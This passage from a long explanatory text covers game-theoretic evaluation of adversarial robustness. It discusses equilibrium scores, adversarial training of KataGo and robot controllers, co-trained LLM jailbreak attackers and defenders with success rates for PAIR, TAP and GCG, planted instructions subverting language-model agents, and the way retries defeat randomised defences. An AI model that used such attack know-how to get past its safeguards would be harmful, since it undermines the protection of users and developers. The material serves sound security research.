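Relative population performance uses only the measured table, so it cannot reveal a4. Exploitability shows the danger from a4 but not the benefit of having D3 available, because the equilibrium without a4 never uses D3. Population exploitability and effectivity both show that benefit, but they require the missing column, so in practice they are only as reliable as the search for new attackers.

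The effectivity of a set of attackers is the success rate that their best mixture guarantees against every possible model. It is 40% for a1 and a2, and adding a4 raises it only to 43.8%. By this measure the original set was nearly complete, even though it lacked a4, which breaks the coin toss 90% of the time. The increase is small because effectivity assumes the defender makes the best possible response, which here is to switch mostly to D3. A company that can't change its model quickly should care more about how often a missing attacker could break its current model than about effectivity.

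A tester can also use relative performance to compare two sets of attackers by the success rate each reaches at equilibrium against the same defences. Against all three models, a1 alone reaches 10% and a1 and a2 together reach 40%, so adding a2 raises the success rate by 30 percentage points. The tester can't tell from this comparison what a third attacker would add.

### The cost of filling a cybersecurity table

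Every new attacker adds a column to the table. Filling it takes a lot of computation in the games that Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) study in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*. Each strategy in these games is a complete policy for attacking or defending a simulated computer network. In one game, the network is made up of language-model agents that an attacker can subvert with planted instructions. The defender can inspect an agent, give it fresh instructions, reset it or cut it off from the others. The attacker can't see which agents the defender has reset.

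PSRO adds policies on both sides, so the number of cells grows with the square of the number of rounds. With 14 policies per side and four simulator runs per cell, filling all 196 cells takes 784 runs. Lanier and colleagues simulate only some of the cells and train a model to predict the rest. They choose cells where the prediction is uncertain and the equilibrium seems to depend on the result, plus a few at random.

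They justify this with a sharper version of the 2ε bound. A player's possible gain depends only on errors against strategies that the opponent uses at equilibrium, so errors elsewhere do no harm. If the defender has n_D policies, of which s_D have weight at equilibrium, and the attacker has n_A and s_A, the number of cells that matter is

n_D × s_A + n_A × s_D − s_D × s_A.

If each side has 21 policies and uses two of them, 80 of the 441 cells involve at least one policy in use. If each side uses 12, the count rises to 360, so skipping the other cells saves little. In the paper's tests, the tightest form of the new bound averaged a quarter the size of the old one.

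In an artificial game with a known solution, the method reached an exploitability of 0.024 (as a fraction of the payoff range) with 256 simulator runs. The best rival method reached 0.091 with the same number of runs. Filling every cell took 784 runs and reached 0.036, though the gap between 0.036 and 0.024 could be due to chance. In a version of Blotto, where more policies have weight at equilibrium, filling every cell did better than the method, reaching 0.045 compared with 0.082.

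The tests on simulated networks were much smaller. For the network of language-model agents, the table had seven policies per side, and Lanier and colleagues had already measured 36 of its 49 cells. Their method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one more cell, while a version that chose cells at random needed four. On an ordinary network with six policies per side, their method again needed one new cell, while two other methods needed most of the remaining 11. On a third simulator, the method had no advantage because the differences between policies were smaller than the random variation between runs.

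For these networks, exploitability means the gain from switching to another policy in the same small table. The results show that a tester can find a table's equilibrium with little testing, but they don't show how the defence would do against an attacker outside the table. Even inside the table, the method can skip a result that a defender needs. Attacker a3 succeeds 95% of the time against D3 and 15% of the time against D1 and D2. With a1, a2 and a3 in the table, the formula counts eight of the nine cells as mattering and leaves out D3 against a3, the result that a company using D3 would most need to know.

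## Does training against a population protect a model from new attackers?

Developers use attackers to train models as well as to test them. Suppose a developer trains D1 until a1 and a2 each succeed only 5% of the time. The attack success rate is then 5% in the worst case, on the average with any weights, and against any mixture of the two. But a4, the attacker that nobody tested, might still succeed 90% of the time if D1 has learned defenses that work only against a1 and a2.

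Researchers can check whether a model trained against a population withstands new attackers in three ways. They can test it on held-out attackers, which played no part in its training. They can use cross-play, which pairs the model with attackers from a different training run. They can also train a new attacker against the finished model.

### Swapping attackers between training runs

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky, Du and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk or run while an attacker interfered with their movements. Most earlier work had used one attacker per robot. To illustrate the weakness of that approach, the paper describes a robot that learns to walk east while an attacker supplies wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction.

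An alternative method trains a robot against a small population of attackers, picking one at random for each practice run, and all the attackers keep learning. Once the robot can cancel one attacker's push, another can gain by pushing in a different direction.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether the robots' robustness generalized by pitting them against attackers from other training runs, which differed only in their random starting points. Robots trained with one attacker did well against that attacker and very badly against the others. Robots trained with three attackers remained robust against attackers from every run.

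The comparison has a gap, because the two groups of robots didn't face the same opponents. Robots trained with one attacker met attackers from other single-attacker runs, and robots trained with three met trios from other three-attacker runs. Each member of a trio had received about a third of the practice, so it may have been weaker. The results for trios are also averages, which could hide one strong attacker. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers may have been weaker, but point out that the robots also coped better with unfamiliar friction. These are the average rewards in that test, where higher is better:

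| Robot | No attacker in training | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Going from one attacker to three raised the reward by 75% for Hopper, 7% for Half-Cheetah and 2% for Ant, so the supporting evidence is strong only for Hopper. Even for Hopper, adding more than three attackers didn't help further, perhaps because each one got less training.

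### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The attackers in the swap test had learned against other robots. Training an attacker against the finished model is a harder test. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) applied it to KataGo, the Go program that a much weaker program had learned to beat. Robustness ought to be easy to achieve in Go, since an attacker can only make legal moves and even amateurs can learn to defend against the original attack.

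KataGo's developer began adding positions from that attack to the program's training in December 2022. Later versions resisted the attackers covered by their training but still lost many games to new ones. The table shows results with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move:

| KataGo version | Games won by a new attacker | Attacker's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 97% | 10% |
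| May 2023 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 9% |

In February 2024 the developer added positions from two attackers that had beaten the December version. By May, one attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the other's, at a lower search setting, from 91% to 0%. The next attacker still won 75% of its games, so testing only the first two would have made the problem look almost solved.

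Tseng and colleagues then repeated the process for nine rounds, trying to reach a point where no attacks were left. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. They also played every attacker against every version of KataGo.

In the resulting table, whichever side trained last usually wins. With at least 16 positions searched per move, a model typically beats the attacker it has just trained on and all earlier attackers. An attacker typically beats the model it trained on and all earlier models. The final model lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but did much worse against new ones:

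| New attacker | Positions searched by the final model | Games won by the attacker | Attacker's compute, as a share of the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 9 attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Round 9 attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Fresh attacker, started from an early version of the original | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Fresh attacker, started from the finished original | 512 | 91% | 9% |

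The 5% figure understates the fresh attacker's compute relative to the defence, because most of the model's compute had gone into learning ordinary Go before the nine rounds began. The defence added about 6,600 days on one graphics processor, and the fresh attacker took about 1,400, or roughly a fifth as much.

The defence did give some protection, since the fresh attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. But it also weakened the model's play. The undefended KataGo beat the final model in 66% of their games when both searched 4,096 positions.

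Almost all the reliable attacks work because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. To a human, these attacks are minor variations of one another and equally easy to counter. KataGo learned to handle each variation it trained on, but that didn't reliably help it against the next one. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it had the same weakness, losing 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it. They suggested policy-space response oracles as a possible remedy but did not test them.

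A much smaller experiment, on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers, had a similar result. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training reduced the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the improved network, then found a different weak point.

### Three definitions of robustness for a Go program

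Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness, all concerned with the worst case.

A program is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not get a much better result by taking over some of its decisions. A hypothetical all-knowing observer chooses which decisions to hand over, and the person must do better consistently and deliberately, without the benefit of hindsight. All the defended versions fail this test, because an amateur could avoid the losing blunders almost every time.

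Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train a successful attacker. For a model m and a level p,

T(m,p) = the minimum compute that produces an attacker winning at least a share 1 − p of games against m,

where the attacker may use no more compute per move than m does. This resembles the cost to break a language model, except that it counts the attacker's training. Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so experiments give only an upper bound on T. At the 50% level there is always a trivial bound, because an exact copy of m wins half its games and costs as much to train as m did. For the final model, the fresh attackers lower the bound to 5% of that cost at 512 positions, and the round 9 attacker lowers it to 26% at 4,096. At 65,536 positions, the round 9 attacker wins too few games to give a bound at the 50% level.

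Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more positions. A natural baseline is how quickly it improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. By this definition, the final model is fairly robust to the fresh attacker whose win rate dropped from 81% to 4%, even though it fails the other two definitions because of the same attacker. None of the defended programs does well on this measure against the strongest attackers either.

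### Training language models against attackers that learn

Co-training language models means training an attacker and a defender together, so that each adapts to the other. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, one model plays both roles in a zero-sum game. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate models and a game that isn't zero-sum. It rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. If the attacker were rewarded whenever the defender did badly, it could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish.

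They then ran three established attack methods, none of which they had used in training, directly against each defender. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, while GCG usually produces unreadable ones. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in percent:

| Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Attacker from the two-model game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
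| One model in both roles | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Two separate models | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |

For the model in the last row, the training partner's success rate of 11.3% is close to the rates for PAIR and TAP but less than half the rate for GCG. Paulus and colleagues deliberately trained only against readable attacks, so training helped least against the kind they left out. The one-model method does better only against GCG, and its worst case is much higher (40.9% against 25.3%).

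Most of the improvement didn't require an attacker that learned to attack better. When the attacker learned only the required format, the success rate on WildJailbreak, a fixed set of attacks, fell from 69.6% to 16.6%. When the attacker kept improving, it fell to 8.5%, roughly half that. Fresh examples seem to account for much of the improvement.

How well training protects a model depends heavily on which attacks it trains on. *Active Attacks* (2025) trained one small model on attacks that another model had written from examples. The share of such attacks it blocked rose from 98.6% to 99.3%. Against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the share rose from 9.7% to only 13.3%, so the defence barely helped where the model was weak.

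Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, report something close to the robot swap test for language models. They co-trained their own attacker and defender and compared them with a pair trained by the method in *MAGIC* (2026), which also alternates between improving the two sides. The same judge scored every cell of this table, which gives attack success rates in percent:

| Attacker | MAGIC defender | DACE defender |
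|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| MAGIC, end of training | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| DACE, end of training | 16.3 | 5.3 |

The MAGIC defender fails four times as often against the DACE attacker as against the MAGIC attacker it trained with, partly because the MAGIC attacker had become weak. Against four other models, the MAGIC attacker's success rate averaged 14.3%, compared with 33.5% for the untrained attacker it started from.

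The DACE attacker averaged 67.7% against those four models, so it isn't weak in general. But it does only half as well against the DACE defender as the untrained attacker does. The defender has apparently learned to resist this particular partner. In both cases, the partner's success rate makes the defender look safer than it is. The table contains only one pair per method, so a second training run could change the figures.

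In the DACE run, attackers succeeded 1.6% to 3.4% of the time against the defender from the same stage, and never more than 1.9% against later defenders. Held-out attackers succeeded much more often against the finished Qwen2.5-7B defender, from 10.3% for GCG to 42.8% for AutoDAN-Turbo, though these rates are still well below the 43.9% and 75.0% they achieved against the model before training. Some of the gap between familiar and held-out attackers may come from the use of different judges. On unaltered harmful requests from the same benchmark, the defender failed 0.9% of the time when scored by the judge used in training, but 12.2% when scored by the judge used for the held-out attackers.

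The DACE attacker writes a single prompt, but Yu and colleagues tested attacks spread over several turns of conversation. With ten strategies allowed per request, at least one succeeded on 79.1% of requests after training, down from 94.9% before.

Other studies find that co-training helps against held-out attackers. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested a defender on five held-out families of attack and cut its average harm score by 43.2%, with no refusals of harmless requests. In *GPT-Red* (2026), robustness to held-out prompt injections rose almost steadily as an attacker and defender trained together. But these results don't show how the finished defenders would do against a new attacker trained specifically to beat them.

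### Why trained attackers become alike

Training against a population protects a model only if the population's members differ. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that its co-trained attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches. The defender's failure rate fell by three-quarters on HarmBench (from 18.8% to 4.7%), but by only about two-fifths (from 39.3% to 24.0%) on DAN, a collection of attacks in a different style. The researchers suspect that the narrow training attacks explain the difference. A defender trained with a larger attacker did better on all four benchmarks, so the attacker's strength matters too.

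*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the narrowing in three more co-training runs. The measure is the average distance between an attacker's attempts at the same request, divided by the untrained attacker's average. The distances come from a language model that places similar texts close together. After 24 updates, the attackers had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity, and their first-attempt success rates against the original defender had risen by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. Diversity didn't fall steadily, and in two of the runs it rose at first.

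One might expect the defender to cause this by blocking one approach after another. A follow-up by the same researcher, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compared a co-trained defender with one that never changed:

| Attacker updates | Diversity kept, co-trained defender | Diversity kept, unchanged defender |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 89% | 50% |
| 24 | 55% | 52% |

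The attacker narrowed sooner when the defender stayed the same, so a changing defender seems to delay narrowing. The study had only one run per condition, and the two runs diverged before the first defender update, so some of the gap at 12 updates may be due to chance.

The likely cause is that the attacker is rewarded only for beating the current defender, and not for keeping other strategies. In the invented table, an attacker facing D1 does best by using a2 every time. The defender then trains only on a2 and learns nothing about a1.

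Narrowing can also be hard to detect from the text of the attacks. By the end of the co-trained run, 83% to 88% of the attacks shared a four-word opening. Yet a measure based on overlapping three-word phrases hardly changed, because the rest of the wording still varied. Tava did not test the defenders on held-out requests, so these experiments don't show how much the narrowing weakened them.

Yu and colleagues tried to prevent it by rewarding attacks that use rare combinations of topic and style. Late in training, their attacker used 88% of 120 possible combinations, compared with 46% for the MAGIC attacker. But entropy, which measures how evenly the attacks are spread, was almost the same for both (3.46 and 3.38, with a maximum of 4.79), because their attacker still concentrated on a few combinations. Training one attacker against several defenders also improved diversity in *GPT-Red*.

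Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, propose going further and scoring every attacker against a whole population of defenders and every defender against all the attackers. Each score would combine results against all opponents, so an attacker or defender couldn't do well by specialising against one. The two populations would take turns evolving, and each would have several goals, such as blocking attacks while rarely refusing honest users.

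Raj and Deb argue this by analogy with military simulations, where related methods have worked, and report no experiment with language models. They acknowledge that the amount of computation could be a problem. With 100 attackers and 100 defenders, one generation would need 10,000 pairings, each requiring calls to a language model. A combined score that is a plain average would also reward defenders mainly for blocking whichever approach most attackers share.

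### What each kind of test establishes

Held-out attackers show whether training carries over to methods the model wasn't trained against. If real attackers use similar methods, the results can also help estimate an expected score. How much the results show depends on how different the methods are. If Paulus and colleagues had held out only PAIR and TAP, their defender's worst result among the held-out attackers would have been 10.0% instead of 25.3%.

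Cross-play between training runs tests whether a model has learned to resist only the attacker it trained with. Ten runs with one model and one attacker each give 90 pairings of a model with an attacker from another run, without further training. A bad result is strong evidence of a weakness, but a good result is less informative because each attacker trained against a different model, and runs that use the same method may all miss the same kind of attack.

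An attacker newly trained against the model comes closest to a best response, so it gives the best evidence about the worst case. But a low success rate may only mean that the attacker's training went badly. In the Go study, the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 made little progress against the models they were trained against, and those models looked unusually robust until the round 9 attacker beat them all.

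Testers should therefore train several fresh attackers from different starting points and report how much compute each one used. Against the final Go model at 4,096 positions, one fresh attacker stopped improving at a win rate of 4%. The round 9 attacker, which used about five times the compute and a different starting point, won 59% of its games.

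## When can the attacker study the model before choosing?

The fresh attackers in the Go study trained against a finished program that could no longer change. Many real attackers have the same advantage. Someone who downloads a model can test a1 and a2 on it for weeks, then use whichever works better. But someone who hides instructions on a web page may not know which company's assistant will read them. The right score depends on what the attackers can find out before they commit to a method. In the invented table, the defender does better the less they know:

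| What the players know | Defender's best choice | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know which model will answer | D3 | 45 |
| Attackers know only the probability of each model | Coin toss between D1 and D2 | 40 |
| Neither side knows the other's choice | Coin toss between D1 and D2 | 40 |
| Defender knows which attacker is coming | D1 for a1, D2 for a2 | 20 at most |

The worst-case score describes the first row. If attackers can query a fixed model for as long as they like, they will find its highest entry, even one that gets no weight at equilibrium, such as a3 against D3. The equilibrium score describes the second and third rows, where attackers must choose an attack without knowing which model will answer.

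The equilibrium describes this situation only if one defender controls the whole mix of models. Suppose one company uses D1, another uses D2, and D1 has 70% of the users. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page then succeeds 28% of the time with a1 and 48% with a2, so every attacker uses a2. D1 fails 60% of the time and D2 fails 20%. Neither company faces the equilibrium mixture q*, because nobody chose their market shares to make the attackers indifferent between a1 and a2.

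### A model reads the prompt first, but the attacker studies the model first

Because a language model reads each prompt before answering it, an exchange can be modeled as a game in which the attacker moves first. In *MAGIC*, the attacker picks a prompt, and the defender reads it and replies. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best reply to every possible prompt. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires best replies only to the prompts the attacker actually uses. *MAGIC* proves that if a safe reply, such as a refusal, always exists, a defender at a subgame-perfect equilibrium never gives an unsafe one.

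The proof lets the defender choose the best reply to each prompt separately. A trained model can't do that, because its training has already determined how it responds, and it may not recognise a harmful prompt. For example, D1 reads every prompt from a2 and still fails on 60% of them. Each row of the loss table represents one way of responding to all prompts. The developer commits to a row by releasing the model, and the attacker can then study the model before writing any prompts.

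*MAGIC*'s alternating training approximates this order, because the attacker learns to exploit the defender while the defender is frozen. The defender sees the attacker's prompt but not the text in which the attacker planned it.

### What a coin toss buys, and how retries undo it

The coin toss's five-point advantage over D3, the best single model, depends on attackers not knowing which model is about to answer. If they always knew, they would use a2 on D1 and a1 on D2, and succeed (60 + 70)/2 = 65% of the time. If they know in a share s of cases, they succeed (40 + 25s)% of the time, which makes the coin toss worse than D3 when s exceeds one fifth. In a long conversation, recognisable writing styles could easily let attackers identify the model that often.

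Retries do more damage. Suppose each model always fails on the same inputs, so that the only randomness is in which model answers. An attacker who keeps resubmitting an input will eventually reach the model that fails on it. With a1, D1 fails on 10% of inputs and D2 on 70%, so at least one of them fails on 70% to 80%, depending on how far the two sets overlap:

| Tries per input with a1 | Success if D2 fails wherever D1 does | Success if they never fail on the same input |
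|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 55 | 60 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 70 |
| 5 | 68.1 | 77.5 |
| No limit | 70 | 80 |

After two tries, the coin toss is worse than D3, which fails on 45% of inputs no matter how many times the attacker repeats a1. The attacker can still do better against D3 by switching to a2. With no limit on tries, the coin toss is no better than D2 alone and may be worse.

An attacker can resubmit the same altered image until a random classifier gets it wrong. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). If the classifier is right with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. For p = 0.9 and N = 10, that is 35%. If the classifier instead makes its random draw once and keeps it, the probability stays at 90% however many times the attacker resubmits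 the image.

Randomised smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. In tests, using the same noise for every image made the defence more robust to repeated tries, even with the 100 copies per vote that its designers recommended.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether fixing the noise helps an attacker who knows everything about the defence. For two of the three defences, it made almost no difference. For the third, which uses an image generator to clean up noisy pictures, accuracy under attack dropped from 88% to 67%. Alternating between three noise patterns brought accuracy back to 88%, but an attacker who submitted the same image three times in a row would face all three patterns. Randomness seems to have helped this defence against a single try, contrary to the paper's broader conclusion that randomness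 isn't what makes these defences robust.

A defender could fix the coin toss in a similar way, using a secret rule that sends identical requests to the same model. Repeating a request would no longer help the attacker, but rewording it might send it to the other model. Assigning each account to one model would prevent this too, but it would give the attacker time to work out which model they had.

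*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes a majority vote over several random draws fixed in advance, and proves that with enough draws the result is nearly as robust as the random classifier. But a vote between only D1 and D2 is tied whenever they disagree. The defender could instead run both and answer only if neither refuses. On the same inputs, a1 would then succeed at most 10% of the time and a2 at most 20%. This takes twice the computation and turns away every honest user whom either model would refuse. Attackers would also start looking for inputs that fool both.

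### When randomising makes a classifier more robust

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, made the theoretical case for mixing image classifiers. In their game, an attacker alters images slightly and incurs a small penalty for doing so. They proved that this game has no equilibrium if both sides play without randomness, because the defender can always improve on a classifier once the attack on it is known. They also proved that a suitable random mixture of the original classifier and a best response to the attack on it does better in the worst case than any single classifier.

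In their illustration, an attacker can initially fool a classifier on eight points. Retraining protects five of them but exposes four others, leaving seven vulnerable. Mixing the old classifier with a new one halves the attacker's success rate on six of the original points and leaves the other two fully exposed. It also exposes three new points half the time, so the expected number of successful attacks is 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5.

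Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the attacker randomise too. In their example, half the points lie at 0 on a line and have a negative label. The rest are split equally between −1 and +1 and have a positive label. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier labels a point positive only if it lies left of −½, and the other only if it lies right of ½. An attacker can make either classifier wrong about every point.

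If the defender tosses a coin to choose between the two classifiers, moving a point from 0 to the left fools only the first classifier, and moving it to the right fools only the second. Half of these attacks fail, so the error rate falls from 100% to 75%. If the attacker always moved those points to the right, the defender could cut the error rate to 50% by using only the first classifier. If the attacker also tosses a coin to choose the direction, the defender can't do better than 75%.

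Meunier and colleagues proved that the order of moves does not matter in this kind of game when both sides can randomise and neither sees the result of the other's draw. In the invented table, if neither side randomises, the failure rate is 45% when the defender commits first and 20% when the attackers do. If both can randomise, it is 40% in either order.

The experimental support for mixing was much weaker. Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a mixture of two classifiers, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the attack in that test was flawed because it followed the average of the two classifiers' errors, which can lead to an alteration that fools neither, even when each is easy to fool separately. Under an attack that took the classifiers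 one at a time, the mixture was less accurate than the single classifier. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) reports a similar result, in which a different attack cut such a mixture's accuracy from 60.7% to 37.4%.

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let η1 and η2 be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each one. Let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either, but never both with the same alteration. Mixing helps if and only if

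P > |η1 − η2|,

and the best mixture is then an even one, with an error rate of (η1 + η2 − P)/2.

Suppose η1 is 50% and η2 is 60%. If P is 20%, the coin toss lowers the error rate to 45%. If P is 10% or less, the defender should use the first classifier alone. Even the largest possible P, 50%, would lower the error rate only to 30%, half that of the weaker classifier. In practice P tends to be small, because an alteration that fools one classifier often fools another.

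The condition also explains why the earlier mixture failed. An attacker could fool its second classifier on every image, so η2 was 100%. If η1 is 50%, P would have to exceed 50%, which is impossible because P can't be larger than η1. Random mixtures may still be worth using to save computation, since only one model runs per image. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained mixtures that were about as robust as ensembles that run every member but needed only a fraction of the computation.

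### Attackers with their own costs and aims

So far the attackers' gain has always equalled the defender's loss. Suppose instead that an attacker values a success at 100 points and that each attempt with a2 costs 30 points, while a1 is free. The defender still cares only about the success rate. If the defender publicly commits to sending a share of requests to D1 and the rest to D2, the attackers compare their net gains:

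| Share sent to D1 | a1's success rate and net gain | a2's success rate | a2's net gain | Attackers use | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 10 | a1 | 40 |
| 75% | 25 | 50 | 20 | a1 | 25 |
| 80% | 22 | 52 | 22 | Either | 22 or 52 |
| 85% | 19 | 54 | 24 | a2 | 54 |
| 100% | 10 | 60 | 30 | a2 | 60 |

This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing. In the usual solution, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. Here the leader sends 80% of requests to D1, for a failure rate of 22%.

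If the attackers couldn't observe the commitment, the defender's Nash strategy would also be 80%, but the failure rate would be 40%. The attackers would use a1 40% of the time and a2 60%, as they did when a2 was free. This mix makes D1 and D2 equally bad for the defender, so it depends on the defender's losses and not on the attackers' costs. D1, D2 and D3 therefore still have equilibrium scores of 40, 40 and 45, even though a2 is now much less attractive.

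The 22% figure is fragile, because an indifferent attacker may choose a2 and succeed 52% of the time. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this is typical. If the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best commitment almost always either involves no randomness or leaves the follower with an equally good reply that hurts the leader. Games in which one side's loss is exactly the other's gain are an exception. In those games, a tie for the follower is also a tie for the leader, which is why the coin toss in the original table is safe.

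A defender can avoid the tie by sending slightly less than 80% to D1. At 79%, attackers who calculate correctly prefer a1, and the failure rate is 22.6%. But a2 is only one point less attractive, so a small misjudgement by an attacker would still raise the failure rate to 51.6%.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, suggest assuming that the attacker will choose whichever reply hurts the defender most among those within δ points of the attacker's best. With δ = 5, the defender would send 75% of requests to D1 and accept a failure rate of 25%. Each extra point of δ here raises the failure rate by 0.6 points. Gan and colleagues proved that in most games the defender's added loss is proportional to δ when δ is small, but even an approximate solution can be hard to compute for a large game.

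### When the public commitment is also a Nash strategy

A defender often doesn't know how much the attackers can observe. This uncertainty does no harm in the example with costs, because sending 80% to D1 is the right strategy whether or not the attackers can study the model before choosing. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) studies when that holds in games where a defender assigns guards to targets. Police at Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have used software based on such games to randomise their patrols.

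Korzhyk and colleagues proved that every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if the attacker hits only one target and a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The defender can then use the Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. Airport checkpoints meet the condition on guards, but air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete round trips.

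One of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong. A single guard covers either targets t1 and t2 together or two other targets that no attacker wants. The defender's payoff is 9 or 10 if the attacker chooses t1, but −3 or −2 if the attacker chooses t2:

| Share of time guarding t1 and t2 | Attacker's gain at t1 | Attacker's gain at t2 | Target attacked | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
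| 50% (Stackelberg) | 3.5 | 3.5 | t1, by the tie rule | 9.5 |
| 100% (Nash) | 2 | 3 | t2 | −2 |

If the defender guards t1 and t2 half the time, the attacker chooses t1. If the attacker can't observe the guard, the defender has no reason ever to leave t1 and t2 unguarded, since nobody will attack the other two targets. But the attacker expects that and chooses t2.

The result can also fail when the attacker hits several targets at once. Suppose the attacker chooses two of three targets. The defender loses 11 points if the first is attacked unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. For each of the others, the loss is 3 points unguarded and zero guarded. A defender who visibly guards the first target two-thirds of the time, and splits the rest between the others, can deter attacks on it and loses 5 points on average. Without observation, the defender leaves the first target unguarded because a guard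 there reduces the loss by only 1 point. The attacker always hits it, and the average loss is 12.5 points.

In simulations, Stackelberg strategies that weren't also Nash strategies were rare with one attack but fairly common with several. People who attack a chatbot can pursue many harmful requests at once, so the simulations with several attacks may be the closer comparison. This gives developers a reason to make their protections against the most harmful requests visible, as long as doing so doesn't also help attackers get around them.

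### A distribution over attacker types

A Bayesian Stackelberg game has several types of attacker. The defender knows how common each type is but not which one will attack next. Each type observes the defender's strategy d and chooses the method it likes best. If p(t) is the share of attacks by type t, and a(t,d) is that type's best response to d, the defender's score is

B(d) = sum over t of p(t) × L(d, a(t,d)).

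The sum is an expected score over types. If a type wants only to succeed, its best response makes its term a worst case. If there is only one such type and it can use every method, B equals the worst-case score. If each type can use only one method, B equals the expected score.

Suppose 80% of attacks come from amateurs who know only a1, and 20% from professionals who can use either method at no cost:

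| Defence | Amateurs | Professionals | Bayesian score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| D2 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| D3 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Coin toss between D1 and D2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

D1 is the best choice, although its worst case is 60. If the defender assumed that professionals always use a2, D2's expected score would be 60 instead of 70, because professionals actually switch to a1 when they face D2. D1 remains the best choice until professionals make up 60% of attacks, after which the coin toss is better. The defender therefore needs only a rough estimate of how common professionals are, and doesn't have to predict which method they will use.

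If every type wants only to succeed, solving a linear program gives the best mixture, as it does for the equilibrium score. The problem is much harder when types have different aims. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, exact methods work only for small security games, and no efficient method can guarantee a good approximation unless P = NP. Some special cases are simpler. In the game that *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) studies, the best defence is to choose randomly among classifiers from one simple family that differ only in their thresholds.

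Each type also has its own points of indifference, so a commitment can be fragile in more than one place. The shares p(t) can also be wrong, and a defender can allow for this by using a range of shares, as with weights on individual attackers.

### Attackers who don't choose the best method

Real attackers may observe the defence and still choose badly. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) reviews models of such behaviour, many designed for poaching. Poachers strike often, do little surveillance before each attempt, and tend to return to the kinds of place where they have succeeded.

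In the quantal response model, attackers choose better methods more often, but not always. The share who choose method a is

share(a) = exp(λ × U(a)) / sum over b of exp(λ × U(b)),

where U is the gain from a method and λ measures how consistently attackers choose the better one. If λ is zero they choose at random, which gives the equal-weight average. As λ grows, the result approaches the worst case. With success rates in percentage points as the gains, the invented table gives these failure rates:

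| λ | D1 | D2 | D3 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 45 | 45 | D1 |
| 0.01 | 41.1 | 51.1 | 45 | D1 |
| 0.02 | 46.6 | 56.6 | 45 | D3 |
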